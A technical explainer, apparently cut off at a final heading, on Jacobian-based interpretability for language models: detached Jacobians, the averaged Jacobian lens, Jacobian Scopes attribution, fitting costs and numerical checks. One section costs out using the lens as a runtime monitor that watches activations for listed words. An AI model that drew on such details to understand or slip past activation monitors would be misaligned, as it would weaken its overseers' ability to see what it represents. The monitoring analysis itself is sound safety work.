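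The running example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", for which Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to words that could come next, including "most" and "first". The input directions decode to variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to tokens with no clear connection to the prompt.

Golden also applies the method to the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which continues the same prompt with "only", the decoded words become intelligible at around layer 25. They start with general terms for bridges and roads, and later layers add "span", "deck" and "coast". The predicted word becomes prominent only in the later layers. The backward passes have to be rerun for each layer's output. For the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, this takes about 14 times as much arithmetic as the final output alone.

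The word lists are suggestive but easy to over-interpret. In the last layers listed for Qwen 3 14B, one direction decodes to "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa", which Golden describes as locations with notable bridges. The lists for slightly earlier layers also include "Saddam" and "Elvis". A search for the nearest token returns a token even for a meaningless direction, and a reader who knows the prompt can often find a connection. To test how much of the pattern is real, one could decode random directions in the same way and ask someone who hasn't seen the prompt to tell the two sets of words apart.

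Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, with higher values for later tokens in Qwen. Golden also compared the decoded words of the two models. In 38 of the phrases, Qwen's secondary directions contained related words in other languages, mostly Chinese. For "The broken", these included the Chinese words for bicycle, vase and window. In 33 phrases, the secondary directions contained word fragments.

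Golden concludes from the low ranks that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire forward computation. The stable rank alone doesn't establish this. Even at 1.06, for an input that points equally in every direction, the smaller gains would together produce a vector about a quarter as long as the one from the largest gain. For the actual input, the result depends on its overlap with each direction:

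$$J^{+} x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\, u_i$$

Here σᵢ is a gain, vᵢ its input direction and uᵢ its output direction. An input direction with a large gain contributes nothing if the embedding x is at right angles to it, so ranking directions by the size of σᵢ(vᵢ · x) is better than ranking them by gain. One can test Golden's conclusion directly by keeping only the largest few terms for each token and recomputing the reconstruction error.

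### Other matrices that return the same output

An error of 10⁻¹⁴ is weaker evidence about how the model works than it seems, because infinitely many sets of matrices turn the same inputs into the same output. For eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, the matrices have about 75 million entries, while requiring them to return y imposes only 3,072 equations.

One alternative is easy to write down. For a prompt of k tokens, let

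$$R_i = \frac{y\, x_i^{\top}}{k\,\lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying Rᵢ by xᵢ gives y/k, so summing over all k tokens reconstructs the output y exactly. Building these matrices requires only the embeddings and the output, with no access to the model's layers. Each matrix has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its output direction is that of y, which decodes to the words the model predicts, and its input direction is that of xᵢ, which decodes to the token at position i. Golden's most striking results therefore also hold for matrices that contain no information about how the model computes its output.

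The detached Jacobian has a better claim than Rᵢ to describe the mechanism because it is derived as a product of the model's own weight matrices with the gates and attention weights that the model actually used. The reconstruction test confirms that the program left nothing out of this product. The useful findings for learning something new about the model are those that Rᵢ could not produce, such as the secondary directions and the order in which concepts appear across layers. These findings also depend most on interpreting word lists.

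The linear map depends on which factors are held fixed when deriving it. For the earlier function y₂ = x₁x₂ at the input (5, 4), holding x₁ fixed gives the row (0, 5), and holding x₂ fixed gives (4, 0). Both rows return the correct output of 20 when multiplied by the input, but the first attributes all of it to x₂ and the second attributes all of it to x₁.

A gated feed-forward block presents the same choice. Golden holds the gate fixed and lets W_up x vary. But SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, so one could instead hold W_up x and the sigmoid fixed and let W_gate x vary:

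$$W_{\text{down}}\,\text{diag}\big(\text{sigmoid}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x^*) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x^*\big)\,W_{\text{gate}}\; x$$

This matrix returns the same output as Golden's, but it takes its input directions from W_gate instead of W_up. Decoding those directions could give different words for the same prediction. Golden's choice is a convention. It is a reasonable one, since it is natural to think of the gate as a switch and the other factor as the content that passes through, but the reconstruction error can't be used to determine whether it is right. Computing both versions takes twice as much computation and shows which findings depend on the choice.

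Fixing the attention weights has a more predictable effect. If a token matters mainly because it causes a head to attend to another token, the detached Jacobian omits that influence, because it treats the attention weights as constants and includes only the information the head moves using those weights. The conventional Jacobian includes the influence because it also differentiates the attention weights.

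### Away from the original prompt

Golden states that the detached Jacobian is valid at only one point and becomes extremely different a short distance away. The journal version calls language models "pointwise linear", which is more accurate than "locally linear" in the preprint's title, because "locally" suggests that the map also holds for nearby inputs.

This limits what the matrix can predict. In the one-unit example, raising x from 1 to 1.1 increased the output by 1.25, but the detached slope predicted an increase of only 0.53 because it leaves out the change in the gate. In a deep network, the same omission occurs in every gate, normalisation and attention head. Each singular value therefore describes how much the model would amplify a direction if all its gates and attention weights stayed fixed, but they would change if the input moved in that direction.

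Golden replies that neighbouring points matter less for language models because their inputs are tokens. No prompt contains a vector halfway between "bridge" and "tunnel", so there is no obvious need to know what the model would do with one. This is a fair answer if the goal is to explain a prediction the model has already made. It doesn't show what the model would have predicted if the prompt had said "tunnel", since the gates and attention weights would change along with the word. Running the model on the new prompt gives that answer exactly, in one forward pass. The reply is also weaker for intermediate layers, where researchers routinely add vectors that correspond to no token.

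Golden's other argument is that the matrices can steer a model. The pilot experiment computes the detached Jacobian from the embeddings to an intermediate layer L for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". It then multiplies the embeddings of a new prompt by this matrix and mixes the result into the new prompt's activation at layer L:

$$\lambda\, f_L(x_{\text{new}}) + (1-\lambda)\, J_L^{+}(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}}$$

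The number λ sets how much of the original activation remains. The steered Qwen 3 8B continued the prompt "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. When asked about a trip to Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B planned a hike on the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Gemma 3 12B described a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

Golden takes this as validation that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. In a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Golden also says that the matrices are effective for steering because they are exact. But they are exact only for the phrase "The Golden Gate", and steering multiplies them by the embeddings of a different prompt.

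The effect also has a simpler possible explanation. If one gain dominates the matrix, multiplying it by almost any input gives a multiple of the same output direction. The operation is then close to adding a fixed steering vector, a well-known technique that doesn't need a Jacobian. The pilot has one example for each of three models, with no success rate and no comparison with a fixed steering vector. A useful control would replace the detached Jacobian with the matrices Rᵢ, built from the steering phrase's activation at layer L. If they steered equally well, the experiment would be evidence about that activation, not the computation that produced it.

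A more persuasive argument for the method, from the same comment, is that it addresses a different question from the Jacobian lens. The review distinguishes finding the variables a model stores from explaining how the model computes them, and places the lens in the first category. It describes a conventional Jacobian as measuring what the model would become more likely to say if a concept were infinitesimally stronger. Golden offers the detached Jacobian as a description of how the model computed a representation for one particular input. That description is correct if the gates and attention weights are taken as given, but it does not explain why they took those values.

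## Fitting an average Jacobian over many prompts

A detached Jacobian describes only one prompt, so a researcher has to compute a new one for each prompt. The Jacobian lens has one d-by-d matrix per layer, averaged over many prompts, that can then be applied to any text. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used it to read activations as words. The lens does not provide the exact reconstruction that Golden's matrices achieve, because no fixed matrix can reproduce what the model does on every prompt.

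### What the lens averages

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t. The lens matrix for that layer is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

E is the average over source positions, target positions and prompts. The source position t is where the activation is, and the target position t′ is where its effect appears, which can be t or any later position. The prompts are sampled from text that resembles pretraining data. Each matrix inside the brackets is an ordinary Jacobian.

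To read an activation h from layer ℓ, the lens multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's own last steps, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

This gives a score for every vocabulary entry, and the user reads the highest-scoring entries. Replacing the lens matrix with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that decodes the activation as if it came from the final layer.

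In one of the paper's examples, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, and words such as "fruit" and "thoughts" also appeared. It switched to "edly", the text the model was about to write, only in the last few layers.

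### From one prompt to a general tendency

A single prompt's Jacobian combines an activation's usual effect on what the model says with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps the effects they have in common. Suppose an activation has two components, and the derivatives of the score for "Paris" with respect to them are 2 and 5 in one prompt and 2 and −5 in another. The average is (2, 0), so the lens keeps the first component's effect and loses the second's, although the second component had the larger effect in both prompts. An activation can therefore have a low lens score for a word and still influence that word's score in a particular prompt.

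The average over later positions matters because models often retrieve information before they need it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball" and other facts such as "Chicago", even though neither word is likely to come next. A derivative that includes later positions can pick up this information, which a derivative of the next-word scores at "Jordan" alone could miss.

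The review also explains why the lens uses derivatives instead of a linear regression from one layer's activations to the final layer's. A regression captures everything that tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions that the model has not yet computed. A derivative mostly avoids this because it measures how the final layer's activations respond to a very small change in the earlier layer's.

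But the lens multiplies this derivative by the whole activation rather than by a small change in it, so the product may not be close to the actual output. The lens ranks words by how strongly the activation tends to promote them, and its usefulness depends on whether those rankings are informative.

### The fitting algorithm

For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the prompt forward and save the values that the backward pass needs.
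2. Pick one coordinate i of the final residual stream. Place a 1 in that coordinate at every valid position and a 0 everywhere else.
3. Run a backward pass. At each layer, this returns one vector of length d for every source position.
4. Average these vectors over the valid source positions. The result is row i of this prompt's matrix for that layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all d coordinates.

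The program then averages the matrices over prompts. It doesn't have to enforce the condition t′ ≥ t, because a decoder's activations can't affect earlier positions, which makes the derivatives zero when t′ < t.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation written for a Mac, combines steps 3 and 4. It adds the same vector of zeros to the residual stream at every position of a layer and differentiates with respect to that vector. The backward pass returns the sum over source positions, so the program never stores a separate vector for each position.

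Step 2 sums over the target positions, whereas the formula averages over them. A 128-token prompt in which every position is valid has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions. The algorithm divides their sum by 128 and a true average divides it by 8,256, so the two matrices differ by a factor of 64.5. The final normalisation cancels this factor, so both matrices give the same word scores. The factor matters when comparing the gains of two lenses or adding a lens matrix to another matrix.

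### Choices that the formula leaves open

The first few tokens of a text often receive a lot of attention from later positions and have unusually large activations. The review therefore skipped the first four tokens when fitting a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B. Gurnee and colleagues also tried leaving out early tokens but found no meaningful improvement.

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* also leaves out the last position. That position can only affect itself, so its sum has a single term, which is close to the identity matrix and would pull the average towards the identity. The collection averages within each prompt before averaging across prompts, so that long prompts don't count more than short ones.

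The target layer can also be chosen: the formula uses the final layer, but the lenses for Sonnet 4.5 stop one layer earlier by default. The paper reports that including the final layer can add noisy words to the readout, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting the next-token prediction. The normalisation and unembedding steps stay the same.

The paper's appendix also reports tests of a frozen-attention version, which holds the attention weights fixed, as Golden does, but lets the gates and normalisation factors vary. This version recovered concepts about as well as the default. Removing the directions it found could change the model's output more than removing those found by the default, which suggests that they were at least as relevant to the computation.

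*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses for eight models, pairs each standard lens with an "R-lens" that halves the derivatives through each gated product in the backward pass. For the product x₁x₂ at (5, 4), this gives the row (2, 2.5) instead of (4, 5). Multiplying each entry by its input and adding gives 10 + 10 = 20, which is the correct output, with equal credit for both factors. The R-lens avoids Golden's choice of which factor to hold fixed, though equal credit is also a convention. The collection reports cleaner readouts in early layers with the R-lens.

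### How many prompts are enough

The paper's lenses were fitted on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but far fewer can produce a useful lens. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 1,000 and tested each lens on prompts where Sonnet 4.5 has to work out a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars" before naming the planet's colour. With only 10 prompts, the lens already recovered these concepts better than the two older lenses they compared it with, and adding more prompts improved it modestly. According to the *jacobian-lens* documentation, about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens.

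The test counts a concept as recovered if it ranks highly at any layer, so a lens can do well while some of its layers remain noisy. In measurements on GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, the matrix for layer 4 had about four times the relative error of the matrix for layer 20. The error fell as one over the square root of the number of prompts, so layer 4 would need roughly 16 times as many prompts as layer 20 to be equally precise.

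Anyone fitting a lens can estimate its error by dividing the prompts into two halves, A and B, and fitting each separately. Each result is the true average plus an error, and the true average drops out of the difference:

$$J_A - J_B = E_A - E_B$$

If the two errors are independent and similar in size, the error of the combined lens is about half as large as this difference. The estimate covers only the noise from sampling prompts. Both halves use the same kind of text, target layer and position rules, so the estimate can't reveal a problem with any of those.

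The square-root rule also assumes that no small group of prompts dominates the average. Gurnee and colleagues found that individual Jacobians sometimes contain extreme values, but that using the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean gave similar results. The mean is much easier to compute for a large model, because a program can keep a running total. An exact median requires storing every prompt's matrices, which would take up 21 TB for 1,000 prompts and all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

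### What a fit takes in practice

On one L4, a small data-centre GPU, fitting the average Jacobian for GPT-2 medium took 22.4 seconds per 128-token prompt, or about 40 minutes for 100 prompts. Even at the fastest setting, which computed eight rows per pass, the GPU reached only 12 percent of its peak speed. The backward pass required 0.95 times the arithmetic of the forward pass, close to the expected 1:1 ratio, but took 1.3 times as long because the GPU ran the backward operations less efficiently.

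For larger models, the rule of 2 × P × T × d gives the following times, again assuming 128-token prompts and a sustained 400 TFLOP/s. The 27B column uses the width of Qwen 3.6 27B, which is 5,120.

| Prompts | 27B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| 25 | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 29 hours |
| 100 | 2.5 hours | 10 hours | 4.9 days |
| 1,000 | 25 hours | 4.2 days | 49 days |

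The GPT-2 measurement suggests that these estimates are optimistic. The review also includes a fit for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. Four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. At that rate, 25 prompts would take about six hours and 1,000 would take more than ten days. The fit in *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* used 250 prompts on an even larger model.

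Existing fits of Qwen 3.6 27B use far fewer prompts than the paper. The review's fit used 25 from the Pile, a large mixed-text collection, with the penultimate layer as the target. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* uses the same settings for this model, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 3 27B, Google's open model. *jspace lenses* used 100 prompts from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and ran the model in a 16-bit format. Two lenses for the same model can differ in several ways, so a study should name the lens file it used as well as the model. A separate collection, also called *jspace lenses*, fitted Qwen 2.5 7B with random probes instead of computing every row.

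Anthropic's library implements most of the steps. Its fit function takes a model and a list of prompts, and can save checkpoints. A merge function combines fits from different machines, and an apply function returns the word scores at chosen layers and positions. The examples use Qwen models, but the code can be adapted to other decoders available through Hugging Face's transformers library. Anthropic released its library under the Apache 2.0 licence and doesn't maintain it.

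### Checking the code

A wrong lens still returns a ranked list of words, so the readout alone is a poor test of the code. *JLence* first checks that decoding the final layer's activation exactly reproduces the model's own scores, and that using the identity matrix as the lens exactly reproduces the logit lens. Both differences were zero on four models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Another check runs the model with the activations shifted a small distance in a chosen direction, runs it again with them shifted the same distance in the opposite direction, and compares the difference between the two outputs with the Jacobian's prediction. *JLence* found discrepancies of 0.5 to 2.1 percent with suitable step sizes. A poor step size can make a correct Jacobian look wrong. On Gemma 2 9B, a step of 0.1 gave an error of 0.5 percent, but a step of 0.01 gave 7 percent, because subtracting two large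 and nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors.

It also helps to refit the lens for a model that already has a published one and compare the two. The code behind *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reproduced an existing lens for Qwen 3.5 4B with a cosine similarity of 0.998 across 12 words, where 1 means identical directions.

### The cost of reading

Fitting happens once, but a monitor that reads activations during normal use adds work for every token. At each layer it reads, multiplying the activation by the lens matrix takes 2d² FLOPs, and scoring all V vocabulary entries takes 2dV. A standard transformer with L layers has about 12d² weights per layer, so its forward pass takes about 24Ld² FLOPs per token. Reading K layers therefore adds this fraction of a forward pass:

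$$\text{overhead} = \frac{K\,(d + V)}{12\,L\,d}$$

One published version of this formula has 24 in the denominator instead of 12, which gives half the true value. The 17 percent published with it for one layer of GPT-2 medium is correct for a denominator of 12. Reading five layers of that model adds 87 percent to the arithmetic of a forward pass, and reading all 24 layers takes about four times as much arithmetic as the forward pass itself. Larger models have many more weights relative to their vocabulary, so reading a layer adds a smaller percentage. For Llama 3.3 70B, one layer adds 1.7 percent, although reading all 80 still takes more arithmetic than the forward pass.

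Nearly all of this computation goes into scoring the vocabulary, so a monitor that checks only for particular words can use much less. For each word and layer, it multiplies the word's row of W by the lens matrix in advance, including the learned multipliers from the final normalisation. Each score is then a single dot product with the activation. On GPT-2 medium, checking 1,000 words at five layers adds less than 2 percent to the arithmetic. The measured slowdown doesn't fall below about 1.2 percent even for shorter lists, because starting each GPU operation takes time.

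These scores leave out the divisor in the final normalisation. The divisor is the same for every word at a given position and layer, so omitting it doesn't change the words' ranking, but a fixed alarm threshold can correspond to different normalised scores at different positions. Computing the divisor requires the full product of the lens matrix and the activation, which would roughly double the arithmetic for the 1,000-word list. Gurnee and colleagues also use cosine similarity, which corrects for the length of the activation instead.

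Applying a softmax to the short list would create false alarms because the probabilities always sum to one. With a list of violent words, some would receive substantial probability even in a conversation about the weather.

Compressing the lens matrix doesn't help much. On GPT-2 medium, keeping 90 percent of the sum of its squared gains required between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 directions, depending on the layer. Multiplying by a compressed matrix in two steps saves arithmetic only with fewer than 512 directions, half the width.

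### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens has one direction for each vocabulary entry, so it can only show concepts that fit into a single token. The paper's example, "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads), appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the user has to notice that they belong together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", the user can't tell whether the model has connected the number to the legs.

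The concepts the lens can name therefore depend partly on the tokeniser. Qwen's vocabulary includes a single token for the Chinese phrase meaning "what does it mean", and the review reports finding it in readouts for ambiguous sentences. The review suggests that models with mainly English vocabularies represent something similar, but a single-token lens would have no single entry for it. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B that instead compares activations with more than 13,000 stored directions for words and phrases such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

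Readouts are also noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may not yet contain concepts the model could put into words, or may represent them in a form that an averaged linear map to a distant layer can't capture. More prompts would reduce the sampling noise but wouldn't fix either problem. For most uses it makes sense to stop the backward pass when it reaches these layers, which saves about a third of the arithmetic and avoids fitting the layers that need the most prompts.

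## Computing only the parts of the Jacobian that are needed

Many questions about a model don't require all 8,192 rows of its Jacobian. To find out which words in a prompt made the model predict "Paris", a researcher needs only one weighted sum of the rows, which takes one backward pass. Under the earlier assumptions for Llama 3.3 70B and a 128-token prompt, that pass takes 45 milliseconds of arithmetic, compared with six minutes for the full Jacobian. It therefore helps to choose the question first and then find the smallest computation that answers it.

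### One backward pass for one direction

Liu and colleagues built their attribution method, Jacobian Scopes, on this saving. Each input token t gets the score

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert$$

Here Jₜ is the conventional Jacobian from the token's embedding to the final normalised vector y, and v is an output direction that the researcher chooses. The score is the largest change along v that a small change to the embedding can cause, divided by the size of the change to the embedding. One backward pass from v gives the scores for every token in the prompt. The method has three versions, which differ only in v.

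Semantic Scope sets v to a word's row of the unembedding matrix W to explain that word's logit. In one example, it traced Llama 3.2's prediction of "liberal" for the subject of a text mainly to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Setting v to the difference between two words' rows would explain why the model ranks one word above the other.

Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution over next words, which suits tasks like translation where several continuations are acceptable. It measures change by the KL divergence between the original and the altered distribution. This divergence is zero at the original input and positive elsewhere, so its gradient there is zero and an ordinary gradient method would give every token a score of zero. Liu and colleagues therefore use the second derivative, which depends on the Fisher information matrix

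$$F = W^{\top}\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)\,W$$

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. If F has eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, a small random change to token t causes an average divergence proportional to

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, \lVert u_i^{\top} J_t \rVert^2$$

Fisher Scope keeps only the term with the largest eigenvalue, so v is u₁ and one backward pass is enough. Finding u₁ requires only W and p, with no further passes through the network.

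Temperature Scope sets v to the direction of y, so it explains the length of y. If y gets longer without changing direction, the logits move further apart and the prediction becomes more confident. Liu and colleagues recommend this version for number sequences. When Llama 3.2 continued a chaotic series, its confidence depended on earlier stretches that resembled the latest values. For a random walk, it depended mostly on recent values. Interpreting the result as confidence assumes that the direction of y stays fixed, but changing a real token usually changes both the direction and the length of y.

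None of the three scores has a sign, so a high score doesn't show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

The same saving applies to the Jacobian lens. *JLence* computes the lens direction for a single word with one backward pass per prompt, starting from the word's row of W. At the speed assumed earlier, someone monitoring 50 words in Llama 3.3 70B could fit the words' directions on 1,000 prompts in under 40 minutes, compared with 4.2 days for the full matrices.

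*JLence* also reads single activations without forming the matrix. It estimates the product of the averaged Jacobian and the activation, then decodes the result into scores for the whole vocabulary. On a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, this readout ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of Gemma 2 9B, six layers before the logit lens did. The calculation has to be repeated for every new activation and layer, so when reading all 80 layers of a model like Llama 3.3 70B, fitting the full lens takes less computation after one or two hundred activations.

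### Testing the scores by removing tokens

A derivative describes the effect of small changes to an embedding, but people usually want to know what would happen without the word. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing words by replacing the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of token embeddings with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a story passage) and IWSLT2017 (translating German talks into English).

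The best Scope significantly outperformed the best established gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients won the other, Gemma 3 4B on translation. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from all-zero embeddings to the real ones, and took about 20 times as much computation. The researchers picked the best method on each side from the same results they then tested, which can exaggerate a difference, but the p-values for the ten wins are all 0.0004 or lower.

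The improvements are small, however. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, removing random tokens gave a score of −0.26 (more negative is better), the best established method reached −1.28, and Fisher Scope reached −1.32. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using any gradient at all. The stronger argument for Fisher and Temperature Scope is that they match methods that require the correct word as input, without requiring it themselves.

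Setting embeddings to zero gives the model an input that never occurred in training. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 cases, though for Gemma 3 1B all the gradient methods were within 0.02 of one another.

### Finding the largest gains without the matrix

If no direction is known in advance, the natural choice is the directions with the largest gains. Repeated multiplication by the Jacobian and its transpose finds them. For the small matrix from the first section,

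$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

start with the input direction (1, 0). Multiplying by J gives (3, 4), and multiplying that by the transpose gives (25, 20), or (0.78, 0.62) after scaling to length 1. A second round gives (0.72, 0.70), already close to the true leading direction, (0.71, 0.71). Each round shrinks the unwanted component by the squared ratio of the two gains, here a factor of nine.

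In a language model, a forward-mode pass multiplies by J and a backward pass multiplies by its transpose. To find the 16 largest gains for one token, a program can carry 24 vectors, since the spare ones speed up convergence:

1. Draw 24 random input directions and orthogonalise them, so that they are at right angles and have length 1.
2. Multiply each by J with a forward-mode pass, and orthogonalise the 24 results to get a matrix Q.
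3. Multiply each column of Q by the transpose of J with a backward pass. Together the results form the 24-by-d matrix B = QᵀJ.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of B. Its singular values estimate the gains, and its right singular vectors estimate the input directions.
5. If the largest 16 gains have changed noticeably since the last round, return to step 2 with these input directions.
6. Multiply the left singular vectors of B by Q to get the output directions, and keep the first 16 of each.

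Orthogonalising stops all 24 vectors from converging to the same leading direction. Each round takes 48 passes, so three rounds take 144, compared with 8,192 to compute every row. Three rounds may not be enough if the sixteenth and twenty-fifth gains are nearly equal, because each round multiplies the error in the sixteenth direction by roughly the square of the ratio of the twenty-fifth gain to the sixteenth.

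The Lanczos method uses the same two products but works with one vector at a time and combines information from all previous steps. It usually needs fewer products, but they have to run one after another. The method above can run 24 products at once, which suits a GPU that would otherwise spend its time reading weights.

Golden used a Lanczos method to compute the top 16 singular vectors of the detached Jacobian of Gemma 3 4B for prompts of up to 100 tokens. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the method handled more than 400 tokens when computing only the top vector for each token. Golden notes that the reconstruction is somewhat less precise because the method omits the remaining directions.

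Long prompts remove much of the saving in passes. A backward pass returns a row for every token only if all tokens share the same starting vector, but each token's matrix has its own output directions. Decomposing 100 matrices separately, with 16 vectors each, takes 3,200 products per round. Gemma 3 4B has a width of 2,560, so 2,560 backward passes would give every row for all 100 tokens, and the matrices would take only 2.6 GB in float32.

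To keep the number of passes from growing with the length of the prompt, one can place the token matrices side by side and decompose them as one wide matrix. Each forward-mode pass then changes all the tokens at once. This finds the leading directions for the prompt as a whole, so it may miss a direction that matters for only one token.

### Random probes

Random probes estimate the whole matrix from a small number of backward passes. Let z be a vector whose d entries are each +1 or −1 at random. A backward pass from z returns zᵀJ, and multiplying this by z gives a d-by-d matrix. The average of zzᵀ over many draws is the identity matrix, so the average of these estimates is J. With m probes, the estimate is

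$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,(z_i^{\top} J)$$

The error with one probe is (zzᵀ − I)J. Since zᵀz = d,

$$(zz^{\top} - I)^2 = (d-2)\,zz^{\top} + I$$

which averages to (d − 1)I. The expected squared error is therefore d − 1 times the sum of the squared entries of J. Averaging m independent probes divides it by m, so

$$\text{relative error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

For a single prompt, even d probes give an estimate whose error is about as large as the matrix itself, while d ordinary backward passes would compute the matrix exactly.

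Averaging over prompts improves the estimate. The *jspace lenses* file for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with a width of 3,584, was made with 32 probes per prompt and 1,000 prompts. With 32 probes, the error for one prompt is about 10.6 times the size of the matrix. If every prompt had fresh probes, the error of the average would be at best √(3,584 / 32,000), or about 0.33. The more the Jacobian varies between prompts, the higher this error would be.

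The file's description doesn't specify the error or whether the probes changed between prompts. If the same 32 probes were used for every prompt, the error would stay near 10.6 however many prompts were added. A user can check whether the probes were reused by computing the singular values of a matrix in the file, since at most 32 would be nonzero if they were.

The same 32,000 backward passes could have computed every row for about nine prompts, which would give a smaller expected error. Let r be the average squared size of the individual prompts' matrices divided by the squared size of their average, so r is at least 1. With B backward passes in total, the squared relative errors are approximately

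$$\text{random probes: } \frac{r\,d}{B} \qquad\qquad \text{every row, fewer prompts: } \frac{(r-1)\,d}{B}$$

The difference is small if the Jacobian varies a lot between prompts, but random probes never come out ahead on this measure.

The probes are much better at estimating a single number, the sum of all the squared gains, which equals the average squared length of zᵀJ. With 32 probes, the typical error of this estimate is at most 25 percent. Dividing the sum by the square of the largest gain, found by the iteration above, gives the stable rank without forming J.

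### When a few directions are not enough

The 16 largest gains describe a matrix well only if the others are small, and published results on this differ sharply between types of Jacobian. Golden's detached matrices for the first token of short phrases had average stable ranks of 1.01 and 1.06. At 1.06, the leading direction alone accounts for 94 percent of the sum of squared gains. By contrast, the averaged matrices of GPT-2 medium needed between 562 and 858 of their 1,024 directions to reach 90 percent.

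The choice of measure can account for part of such a gap. The earlier example matrix, with one gain of 100 and 8,191 gains of 1, has a stable rank of only 1.8 but needs more than 6,000 directions to reach 90 percent. The choice of measure can't explain the whole difference here, though, because Golden's matrices reach 90 percent with one direction.

The two findings are compatible because they describe different matrices. Golden's matrices cover the whole network for one prompt, with gates, attention weights and normalisation factors held fixed. The GPT-2 matrices start at an intermediate layer, include the changes in those quantities and are averaged over many prompts. Averaging alone can raise the rank considerably. For example, if 100 prompts each had a rank-one matrix, and their directions were unrelated, the average would have about 100 directions with similar gains. The residual stream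 also carries every direction forward unchanged, which adds an identity matrix to each prompt's Jacobian. Averaging preserves this identity matrix but partly cancels effects specific to one prompt.

We don't know how much each difference contributes. One could find out by computing both kinds of matrix for the same model and layers, then averaging over more and more prompts. Until then, Golden's result is no reason to expect an averaged lens to compress well.

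A program can use the random probes described above to estimate what share of the sum of all squared gains comes from the 16 it found. It adds the squares of those 16 gains and divides by the probes' estimate of the full sum. For Llama 3.3 70B, 32 probes would add 32 backward passes to the 144.

Eigenvectors that account for a small share of the sum of the eigenvalues may still be enough for a particular purpose. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the leading eigenvector of F accounted for only about 37 percent of that sum, but using 256 eigenvectors instead of one improved the token-removal score only slightly and required 256 times as many backward passes.

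### Finite differences as a check

Finite differences, the earlier check with two shifted runs of the model, estimate the product of the Jacobian and a direction v as

$$J v \approx \frac{f(x + \varepsilon v) - f(x - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Finite differences need no backward pass, so they provide an independent check on code that uses one. *JLence*, for example, avoids vectorised backward passes on Apple GPUs because they may return zeros without an error message. Comparing the results with finite differences would reveal this error.

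The step size ε has to balance two errors. Curvature adds an error that grows with ε², and rounding adds one that grows as 1/ε as the step shrinks. In *JLence*'s float32 test on Gemma 2 9B, the error rose from 7 percent at a step of 0.01 to 33 percent at 0.001. Trying several step sizes is therefore worthwhile before concluding that a Jacobian is wrong.

The test is much less useful in 16-bit arithmetic. Float16 rounds numbers to about one part in a thousand, so keeping the rounding error near 1 percent requires a step that changes the output by about a tenth of its size. With a step that large, curvature can easily dominate the error.

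A detached Jacobian will fail this check on the ordinary model because it isn't the true derivative. Both runs have to use the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors stored from the original input. The model is then linear, so the step can be large.

Programs that use both forward-mode and backward passes can also check that the dot product of u with Jv equals the dot product of Jᵀu with v, as it must for any vectors u and v. This test takes one pass of each kind and needs no step size. It shows that the two passes use the same matrix, though that matrix could still be wrong.

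### Splitting the model into paths

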